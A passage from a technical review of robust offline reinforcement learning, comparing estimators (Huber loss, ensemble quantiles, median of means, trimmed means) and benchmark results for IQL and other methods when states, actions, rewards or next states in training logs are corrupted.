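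A threshold that grows with the sample size is the wrong choice for the ten targets. The noise has a root mean square of about 263, so at n = 10 and t = 2, a confidence level of only about 59%, the theorem's threshold is at least 263 × √5 ≈ 588. Every error lies inside that threshold, so the Huber estimate is the sample mean, −64.

There are two problems here that share the word "robust". Sun and colleagues point out that they deal with heavy tails, where every record comes from the same distribution and extreme values are genuine. In Huber's older contamination model, some share of the records comes from anywhere at all. For heavy tails the mean of the data is the right answer, and the threshold should grow until the estimator finds it. Under contamination the mean of the data is wrong, and a small fixed threshold is what keeps the false records out. Next-state corruption is contamination.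 RIQL uses fixed thresholds, which Yang and colleagues chose from 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3, so what protects it is the formula δp/(1 − p), and Lemma 5 describes a different estimator. (A small fixed threshold has a cost of its own on clean data with lopsided random outcomes, where the mean was right.)

### The ensemble quantile

RIQL's other change deals with disagreement between networks. It trains K Q-networks on the same log, sorts their estimates for a given state and action from lowest to highest, and takes the value at rank α(K − 1) + 1. With K = 5 and α = 0.25, this is the second-lowest estimate. If the rank is not a whole number, RIQL interpolates. With K = 5 and α = 0.1, for example, the rank is 1.4, so the result is the lowest estimate plus 0.4 of the gap to the next one. With K = 2 and α = 0, RIQL takes the lower of the two estimates, which is the clipped double Q-learning rule that IQL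 already uses. RIQL uses the resulting value, Q_α, to fit V and to compute the policy's advantages.

A low rank acts as a penalty for disagreement. If the K estimates come from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the rank is a whole number, then on average

Q_α ≈ m − Φ⁻¹( ((1 − α)(K − 1) + 0.625) / (K + 0.25) ) · σ

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. For K = 2 and α = 0 this gives a penalty of 0.59σ, close to the exact 0.56σ from the last section. For K = 5 it gives 1.18σ at α = 0, 0.50σ at α = 0.25, and nothing at α = 0.5, the median.

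So five networks with α = 0.25 have almost the same average penalty as IQL's two, and repeated backups can multiply it in the same way. Five networks do better when one estimate is far too low. If the correct value is 80 and one network estimates −400 while the others are correct, the lower of two is −400, but the second-lowest of five is still 80. If two of the five were that low, the α = 0.25 estimate would be wrong too, but the α = 0.5 estimate would not.

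Yang and colleagues also consider the penalty useful in itself. Networks tend to disagree more on altered records, and a comparison of m − Q_α on altered and clean data showed that the altered data could get the larger penalty. A lower Q_α reduces the record's weight in the imitation step. Most offline methods apply such penalties to actions missing from the log, whereas RIQL applies them to records in it. This makes sense if the recorded action is wrong. If only the next state is wrong, the state and action are still sound, so the penalty reduces the weight of a usable example.

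The ensemble quantile cannot replace a robust loss, because all K networks fit the same targets. If they all use squared error and average over the ten records, their estimates will all be near −64, and so will every quantile of those estimates.

### Quantile regression of returns

Quantile regression has a similar name and a different purpose. The ensemble quantile ranks several estimates of one average. Quantile regression estimates how the possible returns from a state are spread out. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, study a version that stores m numbers θ₁, ..., θₘ for each state. The number θᵢ should settle at the quantile of level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m), so for m = 5 the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. After each transition, with learning rate η, the update is

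θᵢ(s) ← θᵢ(s) + η · (τᵢ − the share of the m targets r + γθⱼ(s') that lie below θᵢ(s))

The update uses only the sign of each error, so no update is larger than η, however extreme the target. The state's value is the average of its m numbers.

Bounded updates don't protect the average of the learned quantiles from false next states. Suppose a learner estimates ten quantiles of the ten targets. The lowest three settle at −400 and the other seven at 80, so their average is −64. With 128 quantiles, the number that Rowland and colleagues used in their main comparison, the average is −62.5. The method is designed so that the average of many evenly spaced quantiles approximates the mean, so it reproduces the mean's error. Using only the middle quantile would give 80, but that is the same as taking the median.

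The method can improve precision. Rowland and colleagues compared it with ordinary value learning in nine small environments. After 1,000 updates, it had lower error in the environments with the heaviest-tailed rewards and in those where only the transitions were random, but ordinary learning was far better in the fully deterministic environment. Their bound on the remaining bias is (R_max − R_min)/(2m(1 − γ)²), where R_min and R_max are the limits on rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and m = 128, the bound is 39, while values can range from 0 to 100. Their analysis assumes that all next states come from the true environment.

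### Two methods for heavy-tailed rewards

The guarantees for two other estimators have the same restriction. They allow rewards with infinite variance but require the next states to be real. These estimators address a different problem from false next states, but they can still be tried on the ten targets.

The median of means splits a sample into K groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, build on it because it estimates the mean while keeping a few extreme rewards from ruining the estimate. K is 8 log(2/f), rounded up, where f is the accepted chance of failure, so 95% confidence takes 30 groups. With finite variance and f = 0.01, requiring this confidence multiplies the error bound by about 2.1, compared with 10 for the ordinary mean.

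The method resists outliers only if they affect fewer than half of the groups. With 30 groups, 15 false records can ruin the estimate if they fall in different groups, even in a sample of a million. If the ten targets are split into five random pairs, the three false targets land in different pairs with probability 2/3. Each of those pairs then averages −160, so the median is also −160, which is worse than the plain mean of −64. Otherwise, the median is 80.

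Zhu and colleagues apply the idea to whole Q-functions. Their methods, ROAM for evaluating a given policy and ROOM for finding a good one, split the recorded trajectories into K parts, fit a Q-function to each, and combine the results at every state and action. ROAM takes the median. The spread between the K functions also shows how uncertain the estimate is. In their tests with heavy-tailed rewards, ROOM scored about 1.3 to 3 times as high as the standard algorithms on several D4RL datasets. But if 30% of all next states are false, about 30% will be false in each part, so all K functions will be wrong in much the same direction, and so will their median.

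*Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, by Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), limits the updates instead. It estimates values as a linear function of features. For each transition, the learner computes the usual update and skips it if its length exceeds a radius b_t. After every step it also pulls the parameters back into a ball of radius ρ, so no estimated value can exceed ρ in size. Like target clipping, this limits how much the next-state value can add to the target.

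The radius grows with the number of updates t because, as with the Huber threshold, a fixed one would always cut off the same genuine rewards and leave a bias. In one version it is (ut)^(1/(1+p)), where u is a bound on the moment of order 1 + p of the update's length. As the radius grows, it cuts off fewer genuine rewards, and the squared error shrinks at a rate of T^(−p/(1+p)) after T updates. In the paper's example, which has 64 states and reward noise with infinite variance, ordinary learning didn't settle but the clipped version did, with the same learning rate and the same sequence of states and rewards.

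The growing radius soon stops excluding targets from false next states. If the estimate is already at 80, a target of −400 produces an update of length 480. With p = 1 and u = 0.3 × 480², the radius is about 263 at the first update and 526 at the fourth, so from then on the learner accepts every false target. Keeping the radius at 263 would help only if the estimate started close enough to the sound targets. An estimate that starts at 0 is 80 away from the sound targets and 400 away from the false ones, so the learner accepts only the sound ones and the estimate ends at 80. If the estimate starts at −300, it is 380 away from the sound targets and 100 away from the false ones, so it ends at −400.

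### A guarantee that covers false next states

*Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows rewards to have infinite variance and lets an adversary replace a fraction ε of the rewards and a fraction ε of the next states for every state, action and time step. The bounds of Zhang and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues in the last section also allow corrupted transitions, but they assume that rewards are well behaved apart from the corruption.

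| Work | Estimator | Genuine rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Lemma 5 | Huber loss | limited only through the noise in the target | may be wrong if the errors in the target average zero |
| Rowland and colleagues | quantile regression | finite mean | must be genuine |
| Zhu and colleagues | median of means | may have infinite variance | must be genuine |
| Cayci and Eryilmaz | clipped updates | may have infinite variance | must be genuine |
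| Chen and colleagues | trimmed mean for rewards, plain mean for next-state values | may have infinite variance | a fraction ε may be arbitrary |

Their trimmed mean splits the sample in half. It uses one half to set lower and upper limits, at quantiles that cut off slightly more than the corrupted fraction ε at each end, then clips the other half to those limits and averages it. This resembles target clipping with a range that comes from the data. The method requires a known ε below 1/32, or about 3%, and more than 96 log(4/f) rewards for the same state and action, where f is the allowed failure probability. At 95% confidence, that is over 420 rewards. A benchmark with 30% corruption and hardly any repeated state-action pairs meets neither condition.

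For a reward distribution of scale σ with a finite moment of order 1 + ν, the trimmed mean has an error of order σε^(ν/(1+ν)) that doesn't shrink with more data. Chen and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this error, again because false records can look like genuine ones. An exact answer was possible with the ten targets only because the seven sound ones were identical, so σ was 0.

Chen and colleagues apply the trimmed mean only to rewards. For next states, they take the ordinary average of V(s') and subtract a penalty that includes εH, where H is the number of steps in the task. This penalty is enough because mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the estimated values stay between 0 and H, as long as the confidence bounds hold. One false next state can then shift V(s') by at most H, so if a fraction ε of the next states are false, the average shifts by at most εH.

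A permanent bias would seem to rule out learning the best policy. Chen and colleagues show that it needn't, because a policy depends only on which action ranks first. Call the action gap the smallest difference in value between the best action and a worse one, at states that an optimal policy visits. If

2H · (C · σε^(ν/(1+ν)) + εH) < action gap

for a constant C that depends on ν, then with enough data the learned policy is exactly optimal with high probability. The condition is demanding. No action gap can exceed H, so the next-state term alone requires ε to be below 1/(2H). That is 0.5% of records for a task of 100 steps and 0.05% for one of 1,000.

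The εH step depends on bounded values. Values are bounded in tabular value iteration but not in IQL's networks. Clipping the targets would bound them. If targets are clipped to between 0 and 100, false next states in 30% of similar records can shift the average target by at most 30, whereas without clipping the shift has no limit.

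## Benchmark tests: the damage done by each kind of corruption

In theory, corrupted next states can shift an unclipped target without limit. How much this lowers performance must be measured in experiments, most of which use a protocol that Yang and colleagues designed.

### How the tests corrupt a log

Yang and colleagues start from a clean D4RL log, pick 30% of its transitions at random and alter one element in each. To corrupt states, actions or next states, they add uniform noise to every coordinate, between −1 and 1 standard deviations of that coordinate across the log. To corrupt rewards, they replace the true value with a random one between −30 and 30.

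The noise's stated scale of one standard deviation is the largest possible shift, and the root-mean-square shift is 0.58 standard deviations. Two states picked at random from the log differ by about 1.41 standard deviations on the same measure, so an altered next state is about 0.41 times as far from the true one as a randomly chosen state would be.

The worst-case attacks on states and actions, like the one on next states described in the last section, search within the same limits for the change that an agent trained on clean data values least. The worst-case reward attack just multiplies the reward by −1.

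The learner then trains on the corrupted log for three million steps. Its final policy runs in the clean simulator for ten episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and the reported score is the average over four random seeds. These tests use IQL with a deterministic policy instead of the Gaussian policy in Kostrikov and colleagues' official version, because the Gaussian policy generally did worse on corrupted data. The scores below are therefore relatively favourable to IQL.

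### Scores by element

The table averages the normalised scores that Yang and colleagues report for the HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper medium-replay datasets. In each cell, the first number is for random corruption and the second is for worst-case corruption.

| Method | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 33.5 / 34.4 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 18.6 / 9.3 |
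| SQL | 3.3 / 6.1 | 64.1 / 31.3 | 42.6 / 59.6 | 25.0 / 10.7 |
| CQL | 23.7 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 19.0 | 57.6 / 38.3 | 9.9 / 1.0 |
| EDAC | 1.0 / 12.4 | 77.1 / 33.4 | 15.2 / 39.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 |
| MSG | 2.1 / 6.7 | 38.3 / 21.9 | 20.3 / 26.6 | 7.2 / −0.3 |
| Behavioural cloning | 21.5 / 22.9 | 25.7 / 11.6 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 23.8 / 23.8 |
| Decision Transformer | 51.1 / 50.2 | 20.7 / 13.4 | 60.9 / 56.8 | 51.1 / 50.2 |

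The first five methods bootstrap. SQL, like IQL, learns its policy by weighted imitation. CQL trains its Q-networks to give low values to actions missing from the log. EDAC and MSG train large ensembles of Q-networks and use a cautious estimate from them.

IQL does worst when next states are corrupted, under both random and worst-case corruption. Averaged over the four elements, it scores 31% below its clean level under random corruption and 46% below it in the worst case. CQL is also weakest against corrupted next states. EDAC has the best score in the table when actions are corrupted at random, but scores only about 1 when either states or next states are corrupted. On Walker2d, corrupting just 10% of the records seriously harmed EDAC and MSG for every element except actions.

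Random errors in the current state damaged SQL and MSG more than random errors in the next state did. SQL's score of 3.3 is also some evidence against the view that weighted imitation is what protects IQL, since SQL uses it too and gets almost no protection from it when states are wrong.

IQL's scores under random corruption varied widely between tasks. With next-state errors it scored 36.7 on HalfCheetah, 17.7 on Walker2d and 1.3 on Hopper. With state errors it scored 21.4, 27.2 and 52.0. Its average over the three tasks was lower with next-state errors, but without Hopper it was lower with state errors (24.3 against 27.2). The worst-case results were more consistent. Wrong next states gave IQL its lowest score on all three tasks, although on HalfCheetah its score with wrong actions was less than one point higher (27.5 against 26.7).

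Worst-case noise does not always do the most damage. CQL scored 48.3 with Yang and colleagues' worst-case states and 23.7 with random ones. They chose the worst-case noise by searching for changes that lower one trained algorithm's estimates, and those changes may have little effect on another algorithm.

### Tasks and datasets where the order changes

HalfCheetah is the mildest of the three tasks for IQL, which scores 36.7 there with random next-state errors and 42.3 with random reward errors. One reason is that IQL has little to lose, since behavioural cloning already scores 35.8. Another may be that episodes don't end early. The HalfCheetah log has 202,000 transitions in 202 episodes, so the average length is the full 1,000 steps, compared with about 197 for Hopper and 276 for Walker2d. In those two tasks a learner presumably has to recognise the states that lead to a fall, and errors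 in V(s') can hide them. Some other methods do badly even on HalfCheetah, where EDAC and MSG scored 1.5 and 1.7 with wrong next states.

The order changes more with better data. Yang and colleagues repeated the random-corruption tests on the medium-expert datasets, where half of the transitions come from an expert.

| Method, medium-expert data | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
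| IQL | 55.1 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 83.5 |
| SQL | 16.4 | 86.2 | 96.1 | 82.5 |
| CQL | 21.5 | 86.7 | 94.1 | 54.2 |
| EDAC | −1.2 | 39.1 | 29.2 | 10.4 |
| MSG | −1.4 | 18.5 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| Behavioural cloning | 70.2 | 67.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 |

All five bootstrapping methods do worst when states are corrupted. With corrupted next states, IQL scores 69.7 on Hopper here, compared with 1.3 on medium-replay. The gap may be due to size, since these datasets are five to ten times as large as medium-replay. Copying them also gives a good policy, so errors in the imitation weights may do less harm. Nobody has separated the two explanations.

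Behavioural cloning scores 70.2 with 30% of the states corrupted, about the same as with corrupted rewards. Since it never uses rewards, the noise in the states hardly affects it here. IQL scores 15 points lower than behavioural cloning on the same states, probably because corrupted states harm it through the values it learns as well as through the policy's inputs.

The order is different again on AntMaze. Yang and colleagues altered 20% of the records in four medium and large mazes, and IQL's average scores were 4.8 with wrong states, 5.6 with wrong rewards, 18.1 with wrong next states and 49.0 with wrong actions. They limited the noise in states and next states to 0.3 standard deviations because the methods were more sensitive to those errors in the mazes. They list the reward scale as 30, presumably meaning draws from −30 to 30, although the true reward never exceeds 1 in absolute value.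 The result therefore compares large reward errors with small next-state errors, but even the next-state errors left IQL at 1.6 and 2.5 in the two large mazes.

### Are the noise scales comparable?

States and next states received the same noise, so a comparison between them is fair. Comparing either of them with rewards or actions depends on how large each corruption was made, and there is no natural way to match those sizes. A standard deviation of an action and a standard deviation of a joint angle measure different things, and the corrupted rewards were drawn without regard to the spread of the true rewards.

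Tests at double the scale show how much the order depends on these choices. Yang and colleagues ran them only on Walker2d and Hopper, so the averages below cover those two tasks at both scales.

| IQL, average of Walker2d and Hopper | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, scale 1 | 39.6 | 73.8 | 67.5 | 9.5 |
| Random, scale 2 | 48.6 | 72.5 | 59.1 | 6.5 |
| Worst case, scale 1 | 35.3 | 32.7 | 65.4 | 0.6 |
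| Worst case, scale 2 | 45.7 | 12.4 | 23.8 | 1.2 |

Corrupting next states gives the lowest score in every row, and doubling the random noise in actions or rewards still leaves IQL far above its next-state score. This is good evidence that the ranking on these two tasks is not caused by setting the other noise too low. When the noise in states was doubled, IQL's score rose in all four comparisons, though one rise was only 0.2 points and the spread between seeds is wide (16.6 points for Hopper under random noise at scale 1). The larger noise may move corrupted states so far from real ones that the network can fit them separately.

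The reward attacks have a more basic weakness in that they leave the ranking of actions intact. The random version does so because its errors average zero, as the theory sections explained. The worst-case version multiplies 30% of the rewards by −1, without regard to state or action, so the average recorded reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true one. At scale 2 the factor is −2, the average falls to 0.1 times the true reward, and IQL's score falls from 65.4 to 23.8. An adversary who raised the rewards of bad actions would probably do more harm, but the protocol doesn't test this. For next states, the worst-case search picks the most damaging value in each record, so the worst-case gap between rewards and next states partly reflects a stronger attack on next states.

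### Methods that do not bootstrap

If wrong next states do their damage through bootstrapping, they should not affect methods that don't bootstrap. Behavioural cloning, which doesn't bootstrap, scores the same with wrong rewards as with wrong next states, and under random corruption it loses an average of 0.4% compared with clean data.

On medium-replay data with corrupted next states, IQL scores lower than behavior cloning, at 18.6 against 23.8 under random noise and 9.3 against 23.8 in the worst case. Most of the gap under random noise comes from Hopper, where cloning scores 19.5 and IQL 1.3. IQL also imitates recorded actions but weights them, so on Hopper its learned weights must have been worse than equal weights.

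Cloning is a weak baseline because it imitates good and bad behaviour alike. The Decision Transformer can favour good behaviour without bootstrapping. It is a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent states and actions and from the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the episode. At test time, the user sets a high return-to-go. An error in one reward shifts the return-to-go at that step and all earlier steps by the size of the error, and the training targets contain no learned values.

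Decision Transformer averages 51.1 with randomly corrupted states and the same with corrupted next states, well above IQL in both cases. Yang and colleagues credit its use of history, since a model that sees several past states can rely less on a corrupted one. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that the return-to-go mattered more than a long history on the locomotion tasks, while the reverse held on a set of kitchen-manipulation tasks.

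Behavioural cloning and the Decision Transformer, which avoid bootstrapping, both scored 0.0 on all four corrupted AntMaze datasets whichever element was wrong, including when only the next states were wrong, whereas IQL, which bootstraps, reached about 33 to 66 with wrong actions.

### Records and trajectories

The Decision Transformer has a single score for corrupted states and next states because it reads whole trajectories, in which each observation appears once. A corrupted observation is therefore wrong both as the next state of one transition and as the state of the following one. Yang and colleagues use separate transition records, so one copy of an observation can be wrong while the other stays correct.

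The difference greatly affects the learned values. In the corridor example, an error changed the next state in B's record from C to A, and the values of A and B both fell to 0. Suppose instead that the log is a trajectory and the error makes C's observation read as A. The recorded sequence is then A, B, A, exit. B's next state is still recorded as A, but the record with reward 10 now also starts in A. State A therefore has two targets, 0.9 × V(B) and 10, and B has one, 0.9 × V(A). Fitting these targets with squared error converges to about 8.4 for A and 7.6 for B. The true values are 8.1 and 9, so the error does little harm in this format.

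A trajectory generally gives the learner a record that starts from the false state but has the reward and next state that actually followed. Fitting V to this record pulls the false state's value towards the true state's value, so the network no longer has to extrapolate to a state it was never trained on. But the policy and the Q-function receive wrong inputs.

The corridor example understates the damage, however. In Xu and colleagues' tests on the full medium-replay datasets, UWMSG, a practical version of Ye and colleagues' weighting method, averaged 8.2 with wrong states, 47.4 with wrong actions and 51.3 with wrong rewards. Even RIQL scored far lower with wrong states than with wrong actions or rewards. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Q-learning's dependence on the next state, but they added the noise to whole trajectories before splitting them into records for the bootstrapping methods,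 so their results cannot separate the effect of wrong next states from that of wrong inputs. CQL was an exception, averaging 30.6 with wrong states and 25.2 with wrong actions, although its scores varied widely between seeds.

The format closer to real logs depends on where the fault occurs. If a sensor misreads a joint angle, the false reading enters the log once and appears in both neighbouring records. A wrong next state can appear beside a correct copy of the same observation only if the error occurs after the software has split the trajectory into records. Yang and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that errors can arise in storage, transmission or memory, and that bootstrapping methods usually load four-part records. They also wanted to measure each element's vulnerability separately, and leave the linked case to future work.

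The paper's introduction, however, motivates the problem with data from humans and sensors, where the linked case is the natural one. Independent errors would also be easy to find in a log that keeps its records in order. Each next state should equal the state in the following record, so any mismatch reveals an error, and if only next states can be wrong, copying the following state repairs it. This check works except on the last record of an episode, in shuffled logs, and in logs that never stored consecutive steps.

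### Do other groups find the same order?

Later papers reuse the protocol so closely that they provide fewer checks than there are papers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the original paper's, introduced TRACER in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. Their tables for single-element corruption match the original paper's average scores for behavioural cloning, EDAC, MSG, CQL and IQL to the decimal, so they did not rerun these methods. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* uses the same corruption set-up for learners that continue training online.

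UWMSG does allow a comparison, because both groups ran it themselves on the medium-replay data.

| Who ran UWMSG | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 5.0 / 8.3 | 65.7 / 26.9 | 55.6 / 40.1 | 9.6 / 4.6 |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | 7.3 / 7.7 | 47.0 / 23.3 | 52.8 / 36.4 | 3.1 / 2.5 |

Again, the first number is for random corruption and the second for worst-case corruption. Under random corruption, both runs score far lower with corrupted states or next states than with corrupted actions or rewards, but they differ on which of the two lowers the score more. Under worst-case corruption, both score lowest with corrupted next states. UWMSG was designed to resist errors in rewards and next states, so its collapse when next states are corrupted supports the general finding.

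Yang, Wang and colleagues also corrupted all four elements at once. Under random noise, IQL averaged 20.8, about the same as its 18.6 with next-state errors alone. On Hopper it scored 25.3, far above its 1.3 with next-state errors alone. More corruption should not help, and with a spread of 15.3, chance may explain much of the gain. But the gain would also make sense if untrained states are part of the problem, because noise in s gives V some training on noisy states like those that appear as s'.

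The other re-runs are partial, and one gave very different results from the original. Xu and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with the first, left out plain IQL. Their Decision Transformer averaged 52.4 with wrong actions, while Yang and colleagues' version averaged 20.7. The gap comes from Hopper (63.2 against 15.5) and Walker2d (59.0 against 10.3), and it is too large to be noise between seeds. The conclusion from the table that wrong actions are the Decision Transformer's weak point therefore looks unreliable. Xu and colleagues also trained the bootstrapping methods for one million steps instead of three million, which they suggest is one reason their RIQL scores differ from the originals. Shorter training could also make a method whose values break down late look better, and Yang and colleagues saw several baselines lose performance as training went on.

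Xu and Chen checked only one setting, HalfCheetah with random state errors, and got a score of about 26 for RIQL, compared with Yang and colleagues' 27.3. Xu and colleagues got 19.9 with their trajectory format and shorter training.

These checks support the broad claim that errors in states and next states hurt most bootstrapping methods more than errors in actions or rewards. The finer claim that errors in next states do the most damage is well supported for IQL on Hopper and Walker2d with medium-replay data, but it has not been independently tested with IQL and does not hold on medium-expert data.

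### Injected errors and natural ones

All of these studies added errors to clean simulated data rather than training on naturally corrupted logs. Xu and colleagues also tested two non-robotic tasks from the NeoRL benchmark, a trading simulator and a controller for storing energy in buildings, but they added the same kind of noise there.

*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) adds randomness earlier, during data collection. It replaces 20%, 30% or 40% of the data-collection policy's actions with random ones in one maze task and one cube-moving task. If the simulator carries out those random actions, as the description suggests, each record still has the correct reward and next state for the action taken, so the value targets are not corrupted.

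Natural faults would probably also follow a different pattern from the benchmark noise. The benchmark corrupts records at random and disturbs every coordinate at once, whereas a failing sensor would more plausibly affect one coordinate for many steps in a row. Such a fault could corrupt most of the records in one region of the state space, even if it corrupted only a small share of the log, and robust estimators would then lack the majority of sound records they need there.

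## Measurements of value targets: do heavy tails explain the damage?

The benchmark scores show how much IQL's performance drops when next states are wrong, but not why. Yang and colleagues argue that wrong next states produce heavy-tailed targets and that squared error gives the extreme ones a large weight, though they acknowledge that many factors may contribute. Their direct evidence comes from measurements on two tasks.

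### The histograms and the kurtosis plot

Yang and colleagues trained IQL for three million steps on clean, reward-corrupted and next-state-corrupted data. They collected 2,048 values of the target r + γV(s'), subtracted the mean, and plotted histograms for Hopper. Reward corruption changed the distribution little, while next-state corruption gave it long tails.

A second plot shows the kurtosis of the targets on Hopper and Walker2d. Kurtosis was much higher with wrong next states than with clean data or wrong rewards, though the text gives no numbers. The paper's formula has a misplaced square and would always return the sample size, 2,048, so Yang and colleagues presumably computed kurtosis in the standard way. A third plot shows IQL's returns, and they conclude that heavier tails generally go with much lower returns.

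That correlation is based on a few conditions, and next-state corruption accounts for both the heavy tails and the low returns. Any other effect of next-state corruption on IQL would produce the same pattern. The sample is also small for estimating kurtosis. One target far from all the others can raise the kurtosis of 2,048 values to about 2,046, so a high figure may depend on very few records.

### Pooling targets from different states

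The histograms pool targets from the whole log, but the loss compares each target with the prediction for its own state and action. If 99 of every 100 states are worth 0 and the other is worth 100, the correct targets have a kurtosis of about 98, even though a network could fit them with zero error.

Kurtosis can also be low despite real harm, as it was for the ten targets from the theory sections. A mixture of two values has a kurtosis above 3 only when the rarer value makes up less than about 21% of the sample. Since the standard protocol alters 30% of next states, high kurtosis suggests that most altered records got fairly ordinary targets and a small share got extreme ones. That would fit with extrapolation error, which depends on how V behaves at each false state.

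In *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction for temporal-difference errors, the gaps between targets and predictions. They studied online learners and found that pooled errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution, especially late in training. They note that the pooled distribution does not show how errors are distributed at any single state-action pair. If the errors were normal at every pair, with a standard deviation of 1 at 90% of pairs and 10 at the rest, the pooled errors would have a kurtosis of about 25, even though no pair had heavy tails.

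Corruption experiments allow a better measurement because the experimenter has both the true and the false next state. The error in an altered record's target is exactly γ(V(false s') − V(true s')). The average error over similar records measures how far the fitted value will shift, and the spread of the errors measures the scatter in the targets. Yang and colleagues' histograms don't separate these errors from ordinary differences in value between states.

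### Tails as a result of collapsing values

Yang and colleagues collected the targets at the end of training, and their own results on Hopper show that next-state corruption sends IQL's average Q-value into a runaway decline. Because every target contains V, a collapse in values changes the targets as well. Heavy tails may have started the collapse, or a collapse that hit some states harder than others may have created the tails. (It would have to be uneven, since kurtosis ignores scale.)

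They investigated the collapse by training a version of IQL with one Q-network, which removes the minimum over two estimates. This version did worse than ordinary IQL under most kinds of corruption, but better when next states were corrupted, so taking the minimum contributes to the damage in that case. In their account, heavy-tailed targets keep producing low estimates, and the minimum keeps selecting them.

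The experiment gives stronger evidence for the role of the minimum than for the role of the tails. Ordinary disagreement between the networks also makes the lower estimate too low on average, so a steady decline requires the disagreement to be large but not necessarily heavy-tailed. Measurements throughout training could show whether the tails appear before the values start to fall.

### The same targets with a different policy

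IQL trains Q and V without using the policy, so an experimenter can change how the policy uses the values without changing the distribution of targets, apart from random variation. Yang and colleagues did this in one test, though they designed it to find out which part of IQL makes it robust.

They used Hopper and Walker2d and corrupted 10% of each of the four elements independently, so about 34% of records had at least one error. They compared four versions of IQL:

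| Version | How it learns values | How it learns the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | expectile regression, τ = 0.7 | weighted imitation |
| Lower expectile | τ = 0.5, so V is the mean of Q over recorded actions | weighted imitation |
| No expectile regression | Q only, with target r + γQ(s', π(s')) | imitation weighted by exp(Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s))) |
| Q-gradient | expectile regression | adjusts the policy to maximise Q(s, π(s)) |

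Standard IQL did better than the versions with a lower expectile or no expectile regression. The Q-gradient version learns its values exactly as standard IQL does, but it scored close to zero, well below behavioural cloning. The same targets, with the same tails, therefore led to very different scores. This supports a rival explanation that the damage depends on how the policy uses the values.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Yang and colleagues describe no control on clean data, and the Q-gradient version might well fail there too, because it selects actions whose values an offline learner tends to overestimate. They also corrupted all four elements together, so the test gives little information about wrong next states in particular.

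IQL's imitation weights, exp(β(Q − V)), support the same argument without the Q-gradient. At β = 0 every weight is 1, and IQL becomes behavioural cloning, which did far better than IQL on Hopper with randomly corrupted next states. Lowering β from 3 to 0 would leave the targets and their tails unchanged but should raise the score to about the level of cloning. Heavy-tailed targets may be why the values are bad, but they can't be the whole explanation for the damage, because the policy also has to act on those values.

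### Heavy-tailed errors in clean data

Heavy tails also occur without corruption. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Q-Value Bias in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that train on a clean log and then continue learning online. For the state-action pairs visited online, the study compared the network's Q-value with an estimate of the true value based on actual returns. On the Walker2d medium dataset, after 100,000 online steps, the errors of four fine-tuning methods had kurtosis between 8.48 and 9.00. IQL underestimated values by 88 on average, and its errors had a kurtosis of 8.70.

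These are errors in Q-values, so the figures aren't comparable with Yang and colleagues' kurtosis of targets, but they can still be used to check whether heavier tails go with lower scores. LAROO in the table is Guo and colleagues' own method, and they don't say at which step they measured its errors.

| Method, Walker2d medium | Average error | Standard deviation | Kurtosis | Score after fine-tuning |
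|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEX | 78.8 | 146 | 8.48 | 42.5 |
| Cal-QL | 55.1 | 109 | 8.54 | 83.7 |
| SO2 | 22.0 | 126 | 8.97 | 100.6 |
| ENOTO | 6.1 | 123 | 9.00 | 110.2 |
| LAROO | 0.2 | 70 | 7.58 | 120.4 |

Among the first four methods, the score rises with kurtosis, the opposite of what the heavy-tail account predicts, although the differences in kurtosis are tiny. The average error matches the scores much more closely. LAROO has the lowest kurtosis and the highest score in the table, but on the HalfCheetah medium dataset it scores 92.5 to Cal-QL's 52.2 despite having higher kurtosis (9.97 versus 8.59). The methods differ in many other ways, so the table is weak evidence for any single cause.

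The average error isn't a reliable guide either. On one medium-sized maze, Cal-QL's average error went from −109 after 50,000 online steps to −289 after 100,000, yet its score rose from 73.5 before fine-tuning to 80.2 after. Over the same period the standard deviation of the errors shrank from 46 to 16, and a nearly uniform error leaves the ranking of actions mostly intact. Kurtosis also fell, from 34.2 to 6.3, so a single measurement can be misleading.

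The paper's best evidence that tails matter is a test that changes only the loss. On the Walker2d medium-expert dataset, replacing LAROO's loss with squared error left the average error about the same (−5 against −7) but raised kurtosis from 7.3 to 11.1 and lowered the score from 126.7 to 105.4. The standard deviation also rose, from 71 to 101, so the harm may come from larger errors in general rather than rare extreme ones.

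Guo and colleagues also fitted a power law to the largest 15% of errors on this dataset. The fitted exponent was 1.96 for Cal-QL, 7.15 for IQL, 10.19 for PEX and 13.12 for TD3BC, an offline method that combines Q-learning with imitation. The last three exponents imply finite variance and kurtosis, so only Cal-QL's errors look heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

They attribute the tails to the search for the action with the highest value and to online data that lie far from the offline data. On Hopper and Walker2d, they measured the distance between each online record and the offline data in two ways. The rank correlation between distance and error was between 0.25 and 0.54. If unfamiliar inputs produce the tails in clean data, they may also do so when next states are wrong, in which case the tails would be a sign of extrapolation.

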